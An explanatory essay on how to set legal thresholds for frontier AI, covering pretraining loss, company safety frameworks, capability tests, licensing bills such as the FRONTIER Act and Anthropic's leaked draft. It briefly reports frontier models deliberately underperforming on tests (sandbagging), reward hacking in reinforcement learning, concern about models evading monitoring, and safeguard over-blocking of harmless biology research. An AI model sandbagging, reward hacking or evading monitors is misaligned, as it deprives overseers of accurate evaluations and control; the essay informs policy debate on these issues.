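On November 22, 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that picks up gains in efficiency as well as compute. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI companies should track how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. The standard score is called the loss:

L = −(1/D) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next, and D is the number of fragments in the test. A lower loss L is better. Perplexity is e^L, so a loss of 0.76 means a perplexity of about 2.1, and the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely fragments.

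OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wants AI developers to agree on limits that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. The limits would be based on loss and other measurements. OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. This loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when models began solving open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

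There may not be much time to agree on when stricter rules should begin. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier pace, but less than five months at the recent one.

Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and explaining why loss alone makes a poor limit. It leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) collects some of Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models:

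| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are more than 15 points apart on the index, and GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but is not the most capable. Loss also tracks capability poorly over longer periods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit based on loss would have missed almost all of the progress in between.

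Kaplan also warns that a developer could shift a model's loss by changing how it trains or tests the model. Worse, a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. The Hugging Face attack lends some support to that concern, since reward hacking is a problem of reinforcement learning.

Comparing companies is even harder. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more fragments than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per fragment. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, with a total loss of 600. A model that divides the page into 600 fragments scores 1.0, while one that divides it into 800 scores 0.75 and looks far more advanced. Dividing the total by the number of characters would fix this, but each company also tests on its own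 private code. An outside body could test every company's models on the same secret text, provided that none of it leaked into their training data.

Kaplan would rather track a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the dangers than loss is, but harder for outsiders to verify. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's capability index relies on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's public index. Kaplan supports giving outside evaluators access to audit such work.

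### Company safety frameworks

The largest developers already use measured capability as their main trigger for stricter safeguards. Their safety frameworks name dangerous abilities in advance and state which safeguards a model needs once it has them. In one test for such an ability, described by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, novices attempt a harmless imitation of the steps in a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without, and the company compares their success rates.

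Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

| Company | Thresholds | What follows | Looser since 2025 | Tighter since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
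| Anthropic | Help with known weapons, help with novel weapons, automated AI research | Stronger safeguards, and an assessment of the remaining risk | Dropped its earlier commitments to pause | Regular risk reports, with provision for outside review |
| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical | Removed persuasion, and may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards | Monitors reasoning when training or testing tool-using models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
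| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment | Tighter security for the weights, and a safety review before release | No comparable change in the September 2025 revision | Added harmful manipulation, and safety reviews for some large-scale internal use |

Anthropic made the most important change. Its early policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, replaced that commitment with a published safety roadmap and risk reports, as Mehta notes. By May 26, the policy had reached version 3.3.

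GovAI, a research organisation, thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. This is reasonable because a false promise could stop governments from acting. But without a commitment to stop, a threshold is mainly a warning, and the change affects more than Anthropic. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, so a company that weakens its framework also weakens what the state can enforce.

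These frameworks also let the developer decide whether its own model has crossed a threshold. Toh and Jain recommend that an independent body certify the result instead. They consider self-assessment fast but unverified, and legal thresholds authoritative but slow and crude.

An independent body would still need good tests. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, warned that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role policymakers expected them to play. In 2026, many of METR's tasks became too easy for frontier models, which suggests that the problem has become worse. A model may also deliberately do badly on a test it recognises, which researchers call "sandbagging". Mehta cites research in which frontier models did this.

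### How Anthropic judged its 2026 models

Biology offers the clearest example of capability thresholds in use. Anthropic uses two, defined in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

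In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1. Two months later, it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Anthropic had 32 participants use Mythos 5.2 on two difficult research exercises, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other rare-earth elements. Of these, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

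Those results suggest that the model is a powerful research assistant. The case against its having reached CB-2 rests mainly on its poor judgement. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original an idea was or relied on research that was only loosely relevant. An expert who made these mistakes would be a poor guide for someone trying to build something new.

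Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what score would have led to a different one. Without an answer, Anthropic could explain almost any result as a modest improvement. Mowshowitz also expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses, causing a sudden jump in what they can do, and he doubts, with good reason, that these tests would catch it in advance. If poor judgement is all that holds a model back, a new training method or a team that supplies the missing judgement could remove that obstacle with little change in most other scores. Naming a score in advance would make the decision easier to check, but the tests could still miss such a jump.

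The evidence also doesn't fit CB-1 neatly. Mid-2025 models gave novices no significant help in the trial, but Opus 5.5 is much newer, so Anthropic may well be right about it. A precautionary threshold is also meant to prompt action before anyone has proved the danger, as Anthropic is doing here.

Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, because METR had just estimated that research at the company was moving about twice as fast as before. METR reported that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its staff and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. A precise threshold is of limited use when the measurement could fall on either side. By August, Anthropic had also updated this threshold and the one for novel weapons, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). Companies should correct bad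 definitions, but a company that rewrites a threshold that its models are approaching needs an outsider to confirm that the new one isn't simply more convenient.

### Estimated risk

A capability threshold does not account for how well a developer protects its model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so a test of that model's capabilities gives one result for both. But Fable has strong safeguards in biology and hacking and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser ones and is available only to approved organisations (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). If stricter rules depended on risk instead, they could apply differently to the two, and a company would benefit from improving its safeguards.

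It can also take account of evidence of risk that doesn't come from a new ability. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents in hacking tests.

The weakness of a legal limit on risk is that the risk is hard to estimate. Anthropic's August risk report relies on a series of claims, for example that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that it would probably limit the damage from misalignment it already knows about. Each claim requires judgement, and a company can reach a lower total by being slightly optimistic about every one. Suppose the law set a limit of one catastrophe in 10,000 years of use. An assessor who put the risk at 1 in 3,000 a year would forbid the model, and one who put it at 1 in 30,000 would allow it. Forecasters often disagree about AI by more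 than this factor of ten. For now, risk estimates are more useful as arguments for outsiders to examine than as a legal limit.

### Thresholds borrowed from bank regulation

Banks have to keep capital in reserve against losses. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators agreed on a system called Basel III, which lets them demand larger reserves when lending grows unusually fast. Mehta proposes something similar for the AI systems that companies use internally, starting with a score for how much damage a misaligned system could do:

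ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute. A is its autonomy and R is its reach, each between 0 and 1, compared with the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems. For example, a model with 10^26 FLOP, autonomy of 0.8 and reach of 0.05 scores 10^26 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 4 × 10^24. If the company connects the same model to ten times as many systems, the score rises to 4 × 10^25, a change that a threshold based only on compute would not capture.

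A higher score would require more testing, tighter permissions or slower deployment. Mehta would count hours of expert testing but give them less weight if the testers lacked independence or access. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours with full access to a model's internals count five times as much as 1,000 hours with ordinary customer access. This weighting would give companies a reason to allow outside evaluators more access.

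The requirements would also tighten across the industry when capabilities surged and loosen when progress slowed. Mehta argues that a moving threshold is harder to game because a company can't design a model to fall just below it. The rules could still tighten at once if a model failed a safety test.

Bank regulators have also faced gaming. When banks used their own models to calculate risk, some chose favourable assumptions, so regulators ruled that a bank's own figure can't fall below 72.5% of the result from a standard formula. An AI regulator could require every company to publish a score from a standard table next to its own score.

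The comparison with lending does not hold for loosening the rules. When lending shrinks, the danger shrinks too, but a slowdown in AI leaves existing models as capable as before. Mehta's scale has a related flaw. It compares a model's autonomy and reach with those of the current leaders, so an unchanged model could score lower next year simply because its rivals had become more autonomous. Regulators could avoid both problems by tightening the rules as AI advances and loosening them only with evidence of better safeguards.

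Mehta also acknowledges that AI companies have no balance sheet of capabilities for an auditor to check, that a surge in AI can happen within weeks, and that no central bank can step in after a failure. The scheme is also untested, so its neat formulas could give false confidence. Its simplest idea, recalculating the risk when a company gives a model more to do, is the best one for immediate use.

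### What mistakes cost

A line that is too low burdens harmless models, and one that is too high takes effect after the danger has arrived. Suppose p is the chance that a model is dangerous. D is the harm that strict rules would prevent if it is, and B is what those rules would cost if it isn't. Strict rules are worth having when p × D is greater than (1 − p) × B, which means:

p > B / (B + D)

In an example with invented figures, if strict rules would prevent $10 billion of harm, a $10 million monitoring system is worth requiring once the chance of danger passes about 0.1%. A delay that costs society $2 billion in lost benefits is worth requiring only above about 17%. Rules should therefore have several thresholds, with cheap precautions starting early and expensive ones later. If the possible harm is permanent, both should start sooner.

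The harm from too much caution is easy to see. Anthropic cut Claude Fable 5's blocks on biology requests by about 85% to reduce false alarms, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It kept the limits on virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can help or harm. The original blocks probably held up a good deal of harmless research, but Anthropic could correct that mistake within weeks or months, while a company that had published the weights of a dangerous model could not correct its mistake.

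A line also has to come early enough for people to respond. At the Epoch Capabilities Index's recent pace of about 14 points a year, a company that needs six months to build its safeguards should start about seven points before the danger level, though no one knows where that level is. Tests just before release would come too late for models already in use inside a company. On December 4, Lifland (2026) noted in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that Kaplan's post gave an internal Anthropic model a score of 186.3 on the company's own index, while the best publicly available model scored 179.4.

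## How would licensing and approval before release work?

Under a licensing system, a developer needs the government's permission before it acts, and the government can refuse or withdraw that permission. The leading AI bills in Congress would instead make the largest companies open their models to outside evaluators and give the government an emergency power to stop a model. The main difference is that licensing requires the developer to show that its model is safe, as an aircraft maker must before a new plane carries passengers, while these bills would require the government to show that a model is dangerous.

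### From safety plans to licences

| Rule | What the developer must do | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Publish a safety plan and follow it | Fine a developer that breaks its own plan |
| Incident reports | Tell an agency about serious failures | Investigate and warn others |
| Outside tests | Let independent evaluators examine its models and safeguards | Demand fixes, if the law allows |
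| Power to block | Obey an order to stop | Halt a model after showing that it is dangerous |
| Licence | Show that it meets a standard, then wait for permission | Refuse, or withdraw the licence later |

The stronger rules need more expertise. An official can easily check that a company has published a plan, but an agency that grants licences needs a standard, a way to test against it and staff who can judge the results.

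A government could license four different things:

- **The developer.** An agency would check a company's security, staff and emergency plans, much as it would before licensing a bank. It could start before good model tests exist, but it would learn little about any particular model.
- **The training run.** This resembles a permit to build a nuclear reactor. It could prevent a dangerous model from ever existing, but officials would have to decide before there was a model to test.
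- **The release.** As with a new medicine, officials would judge a finished product. By then, the company might have used the model internally for months.
- **The evaluator.** The government would license the organisations that test models. It would need fewer experts of its own, but it would depend on evaluators staying independent of the companies they assess.

### How the idea reached Congress

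In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems and withdraw licences from companies that broke safety standards. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that capabilities spread quickly. It proposed safety standards, reporting to regulators and some means of enforcement, possibly licensing. In September, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license advanced general-purpose models.

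Congress did not act on any of this, and Altman changed his mind. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

Anthropic also held off on supporting binding rules in those years. In the June 2026 essay that accompanied Anthropic's legislative proposal, Amodei explains that the company feared an early law would create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. He cites Friedrich Hayek's argument that regulators often lack the information to make complicated economic trade-offs, and the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first, so that lawmakers would have better evidence when they wrote stricter ones.

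### What the law requires now

| Rules | Before release | After a serious incident | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework | Report within 72 hours | None |
| EU AI Act | Test the model, and assess and reduce systemic risks | Report without undue delay | The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it |
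| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Pass a security assessment and file with the regulator | Correct the problem and report it | The regulator can suspend the service |

Illinois passed a third state law, SB 315, in 2026. Anthropic supported all three state laws as transparency measures. A company that breaks these laws can be penalized, but one that has published its framework and reports can release a model without anyone's approval. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislators later removed that ban in negotiations.

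The EU has the strongest powers among Western governments. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It doesn't approve models in advance, though, so it can withdraw a model only once the model is on the market.

China comes closest to licensing releases. Companies must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, and in practice they wait for its acceptance. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process, so a government can review AI products in large numbers. But the rules focus on content, including political content, and they exempt models that a company uses only internally. The accompanying technical standard sets a pass mark of 90% acceptable answers in a sample.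 Officials can set a pass mark much more easily for forbidden content than for the ability to escape human control.

US President Trump signed an executive order on AI in June 2026, but it relies on voluntary cooperation (Quartz, 2026).

### The shutdown of June 2026

The US government has already forced two frontier models offline without any AI licensing law. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an export control order, received on June 12, that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to switch off both models for every customer.

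The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It reviewed a demonstration and concluded that the technique had found only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. According to Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, the Commerce Department had lifted the controls by July 1 but still had not explained them.

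The order showed that officials can stop a model within hours if it runs on its developer's own servers, and that they can do so without publishing evidence or saying what would satisfy them. A company can't fix a fault that nobody has described to it. There is a good case for replacing this improvised power with one that has a clear standard, a time limit and a way to appeal.

### Amodei's aviation model

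Amodei's June essay compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and medicines, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design them badly. He wants rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Outside experts would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks, and the rules would include safeguards against political favouritism.

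A government agency could do the testing itself, or it could authorise private organisations to do it and inspect them. Amodei calls the second option "regulatory markets". He adds that stricter rules may soon be necessary if AI systems come to resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with five cosponsors from both parties, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, each with all the duties of the tier below:

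| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over 36 months | Follow a published safety framework; register; pay for a yearly audit; report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
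| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over 36 months | Hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

The bill would require large developers to register in order to develop or run a frontier model. A company would file details of its ownership and contacts and pay a fee. Officials would have no general power to refuse it, so registration would not be a licence. Only verifiers would need a licence under the bill.

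To qualify as a verifier, an organisation would have to prove its independence from the AI industry and submit a plan for assessing developers. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would decide whether the plan was good enough. Verifiers could examine unredacted records, interview staff and inspect systems, including those a company used only internally. They would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to say how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether its proposed fixes were adequate.

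A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved proved unsafe, unless it had flagged the problem and the developer had failed to act. This strong incentive to be careful is important because the bill shields verifiers from almost all lawsuits. Victims could sue only over deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct.

Verifiers would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a loose standard, and few regulators would certify an aircraft under it. A model that was likely to save 10,000 lives a year could pass despite a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that killed 500,000 people, because the expected loss would be 5,000 lives a year.

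According to Kaplan, the bill's compute threshold would also miss most of Anthropic's 2026 models, so even the emergency power would not apply to them. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but could not lower it as training becomes more efficient.

### The power to stop a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". There must be a risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberweapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evading control.

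The bill defines "imminent" as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", so on a plain reading the risk has to exist now but the disaster need not be close.

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based only on a preliminary judgement and lasting up to 45 days. The company would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making new findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who broke one wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The prison term may matter more than the fine, since a company with $40 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $110 million a day.

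This would be the only lawful way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. It might not have prevented the June shutdown, because officials could have cited other national security grounds. An order that gives no reasons would be especially hard to challenge under this clause.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill put the company's June proposals into legal language, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But it was much weaker than Amodei's comparison with aviation had suggested.

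*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Anthropic's draft bill, which uses the same thresholds for harm as the FRONTIER Act but covers only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model. Evaluators would register with the department, and the companies they assessed could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

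Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that evaluators could certify themselves, and that the department could never set standards for them or define a safe model. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim does think the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's.

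### One model under both bills

Suppose a very large developer trains a model with 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Neither bill would require permission for the training run. The company starts using the model internally in March and plans to release it on May 1. On April 6, an outside evaluator concludes that the model could carry out a billion-dollar cyberattack on its own and that the company's safeguards would not stop it.

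Under the FRONTIER Act, the slowest timetable if the Secretary acts as soon as the evaluator reports would be:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| April 6 | The verifier reaches its conclusion |
| April 9 | The 72-hour limit for telling the Secretary expires; a provisional order stops the model as soon as the company receives it |
| April 19 | Last day for the company to request a hearing |
| May 19 | Last day for the Secretary to rule on that request |
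| May 24 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order replaces it |
| August 22 | A final order issued on May 24 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

The model would be offline for 135 days without a renewal. At the hearing, the government would have to show adequate evidence for its order. The company could not ask a court to review the evidence until there was a final order, but it could challenge the law itself as unconstitutional. A judge could then overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

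Anthropic's draft would be slower and less predictable. The evaluator would have 72 hours to notify Commerce, counted from when it finished its assessment rather than when it spotted the danger. If it finished on April 20, Commerce might not hear until April 23. Officials would then have to prepare their own case and persuade a judge, who would give no special weight to their opinion or the evaluator's. The company could keep using the model in the meantime and could release it on May 1 if the judge had not yet ruled.

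| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| First proof needed | A preliminary judgement that the risk is present or impending | A detailed case that the risk is foreseeable and imminent |
| When the model stops | When the company receives the order | When the judge orders it |
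| How a court treats the government's view | It upholds a final order unless the order is arbitrary or unlawful | It decides every question afresh |

If the company's own staff had found the same ability, the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline might not apply, because the bill's list of critical safety incidents includes theft of the weights and loss of control but not a test that reveals a dangerous ability. The government might instead learn of the result from the company's next quarterly summary, or from the verifier if the verifier knew to ask. Lawmakers could close this gap by adding such results to the list.

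Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft bill in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He wants courts to act quickly in emergencies, as they can with urgent workplace dangers, and accepts that the standard of proof must not be so high that officials never use the power. Mowshowitz replies that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, whereas some AI failures might be permanent. He would halt the model first and allow a quick court challenge afterwards.

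Mowshowitz is right that the shutdown should come first and the review after. A mistaken shutdown is expensive, but it is temporary and much easier to repair than a billion-dollar attack. Anthropic's fear of abuse is also reasonable after the events of June, and 45 days without ordinary court review is a long time for a company whose lead may last only a few months. Congress could address both concerns by letting the Secretary act at once and giving the company a hearing before a judge within a week or two.

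### Where the bills stand

Neither chamber has passed a frontier AI bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the floor.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were also negotiating a bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes its main idea, a "duty of care" that would require companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might also get the power to demand proof of reasonable precautions. The government could block an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not settled how strong that power should be or who would run the tests.

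A duty of care is more flexible than a list of required tests, since it can cover dangers nobody foresaw when Congress wrote the law. But a company may not know what counts as reasonable until a court rules, perhaps after the harm has happened.

The talks had stalled by September 29 (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic risks, and a House Democrat proposed making it easier for victims to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). A bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar goes further than any of these and includes an approval requirement. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

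### Would licensing protect the biggest companies?

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees. One version of the objection is that large companies welcome expensive rules because small rivals can't afford them. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.2% of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion a year on AI, but a fifth of the budget of one that spends $100 million. Altman's 2023 testimony made critics suspicious for this reason.

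The FRONTIER Act largely avoids the problem. The smaller company in this example would have to publish reports and disclose incidents, but only its larger rival would have to pay for a yearly audit and a verifier.

Regulators can also come to rely too heavily on the companies they regulate. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the flight-control software involved. The FAA's approval process had failed, but the agency could still ground the 737 MAX, and it kept the plane out of service for 20 months while Boeing fixed it. This is a good argument for giving regulators both approval and emergency powers, and for being careful about copying the FAA.

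AI evaluators could face similar pressure. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told critics of Anthropic's draft that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act's licences reduce that danger but don't remove it, because a very large developer would still choose its own verifier. The government could instead assign verifiers and pay them from a fund that all large developers had to support.

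Anthropic's draft suggests another kind of capture, in which a leading company helps write weak federal rules that prevent states from passing stronger ones. Hashim thinks the company put its business interests ahead of safety. Its experience in June suggests a more sympathetic explanation, but the effect on public safety would be the same. Companies know things that lawmakers need to hear, so it makes sense to publish their proposals early and let critics examine them. Critics could examine this draft only because it leaked.

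### Do regulators have the skill and the time?

AI companies can pay experts more than most governments can. Licensing outside verifiers would reduce the number of experts a government must hire, but the government would still need enough of them to judge the verifiers and to decide, perhaps in a single day, whether to stop a model.

Medicine offers a partial solution. In 1992, Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers. The agency now aims to finish a standard review in ten months and a priority review in six, much faster than before. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would pay fees too, but only enough to cover the cost of registration. Higher fees could also pay for specialists, though an agency that depends on an industry's money has to guard against the kind of capture seen in aviation.

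The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write the rules for verifiers, and the largest developers would then have up to a year from the first licence to hire a verifier. The first assessments might therefore begin 18 months after the bill became law. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 23-fold by then. The emergency power has no such delay, which is a good reason to pass it even if the rest of the system takes longer.

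Nuclear power shows how slow full licensing can become. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a licence to build and run two new reactors in 2008 and received it in 2012. The reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, years late and far over budget, though construction problems caused much of the delay. Developers release several generations of AI models in four years, so an equally slow licensing process for AI would in effect be a ban.

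### What about small and open developers?

Licensing could do the most harm to university groups, startups and companies that publish their model weights. They have fewer lawyers, and outside researchers rely on open models for work that large companies may not allow on their own systems. Lawmakers have tried to protect small firms in existing laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, for example, partly because it exempts startups that are unlikely to build powerful models.

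An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone knowingly working with them, but not a stranger who had already downloaded the model's weights. Officials would therefore have to block an open-weight model before its release.

The case for a true release licence is therefore strongest for the few models whose developers want to publish the weights and whose tests show dangerous abilities. A rule that covered only these models would leave nearly all open-source work alone. It would still burden the developers it covered, who would lose a market advantage if a foreign rival published a similar model first.

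### Should federal law override the states?

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers covering catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. The House sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still protect children, enforce general laws and regulate how people use AI.

The new override is narrower than the one in an earlier House draft, which would have barred states for three years from passing or enforcing laws aimed at model development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. But the new override has no end date.

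Supporters want to spare companies from conflicting state rules. Cimino notes that federal law also overrides state law on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. A single national rule makes sense when the same model serves customers in every state. The FRONTIER Act is also stronger than SB 53 in several ways. It cuts the deadline for most incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours, adds outside verifiers and creates a power to block. State attorneys general who opted in could sue companies that broke its reporting and verification rules.

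A federal law may become outdated. If Congress set the compute threshold too high, California could no longer extend its own disclosure rules to models below it. The FRONTIER Act lets officials update the safety requirements every year, but Anthropic's draft did not. Hashim notes that the draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. After the criticism, Anthropic said its wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

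A fair compromise would let federal rules override state rules only where the federal rules are at least as strict, which is close to the position Anthropic took in June. An expiry date would also force Congress to review the compromise.

### Are the tests good enough?

A licence needs a pass mark, and no AI test can yet tell a safe model from a dangerous one with much confidence. Suppose five of every 100 frontier models are dangerous. A test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. It would fail four dangerous models and about 9.5 safe ones, so only 30% of its failures would be correct:

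4 / (4 + 9.5) ≈ 0.30

An agency that refused a licence after every failure would mostly block safe models and still let one dangerous model through. Suppose instead that every model that fails takes a second, independent test with the same error rates. About 3.2 dangerous models and 0.95 safe ones would fail both, so 77% of the final refusals would be correct. But 1.8 dangerous models would get through instead of one. These figures are invented, and real tests may share blind spots, but the example suggests that a bad result should lead to a short delay and a closer look before a final decision.

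Regulators have made good decisions with immature science before. In 1960, a drug company asked the FDA to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer, had no proof that it was dangerous, but she thought the evidence of its safety was poor and kept asking for more. By late 1961, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but very few in the United States. Kelsey could wait because the company had to show that the drug was safe. Under either of the AI bills, an official with the same doubts and no evidence of danger could not stop a release.

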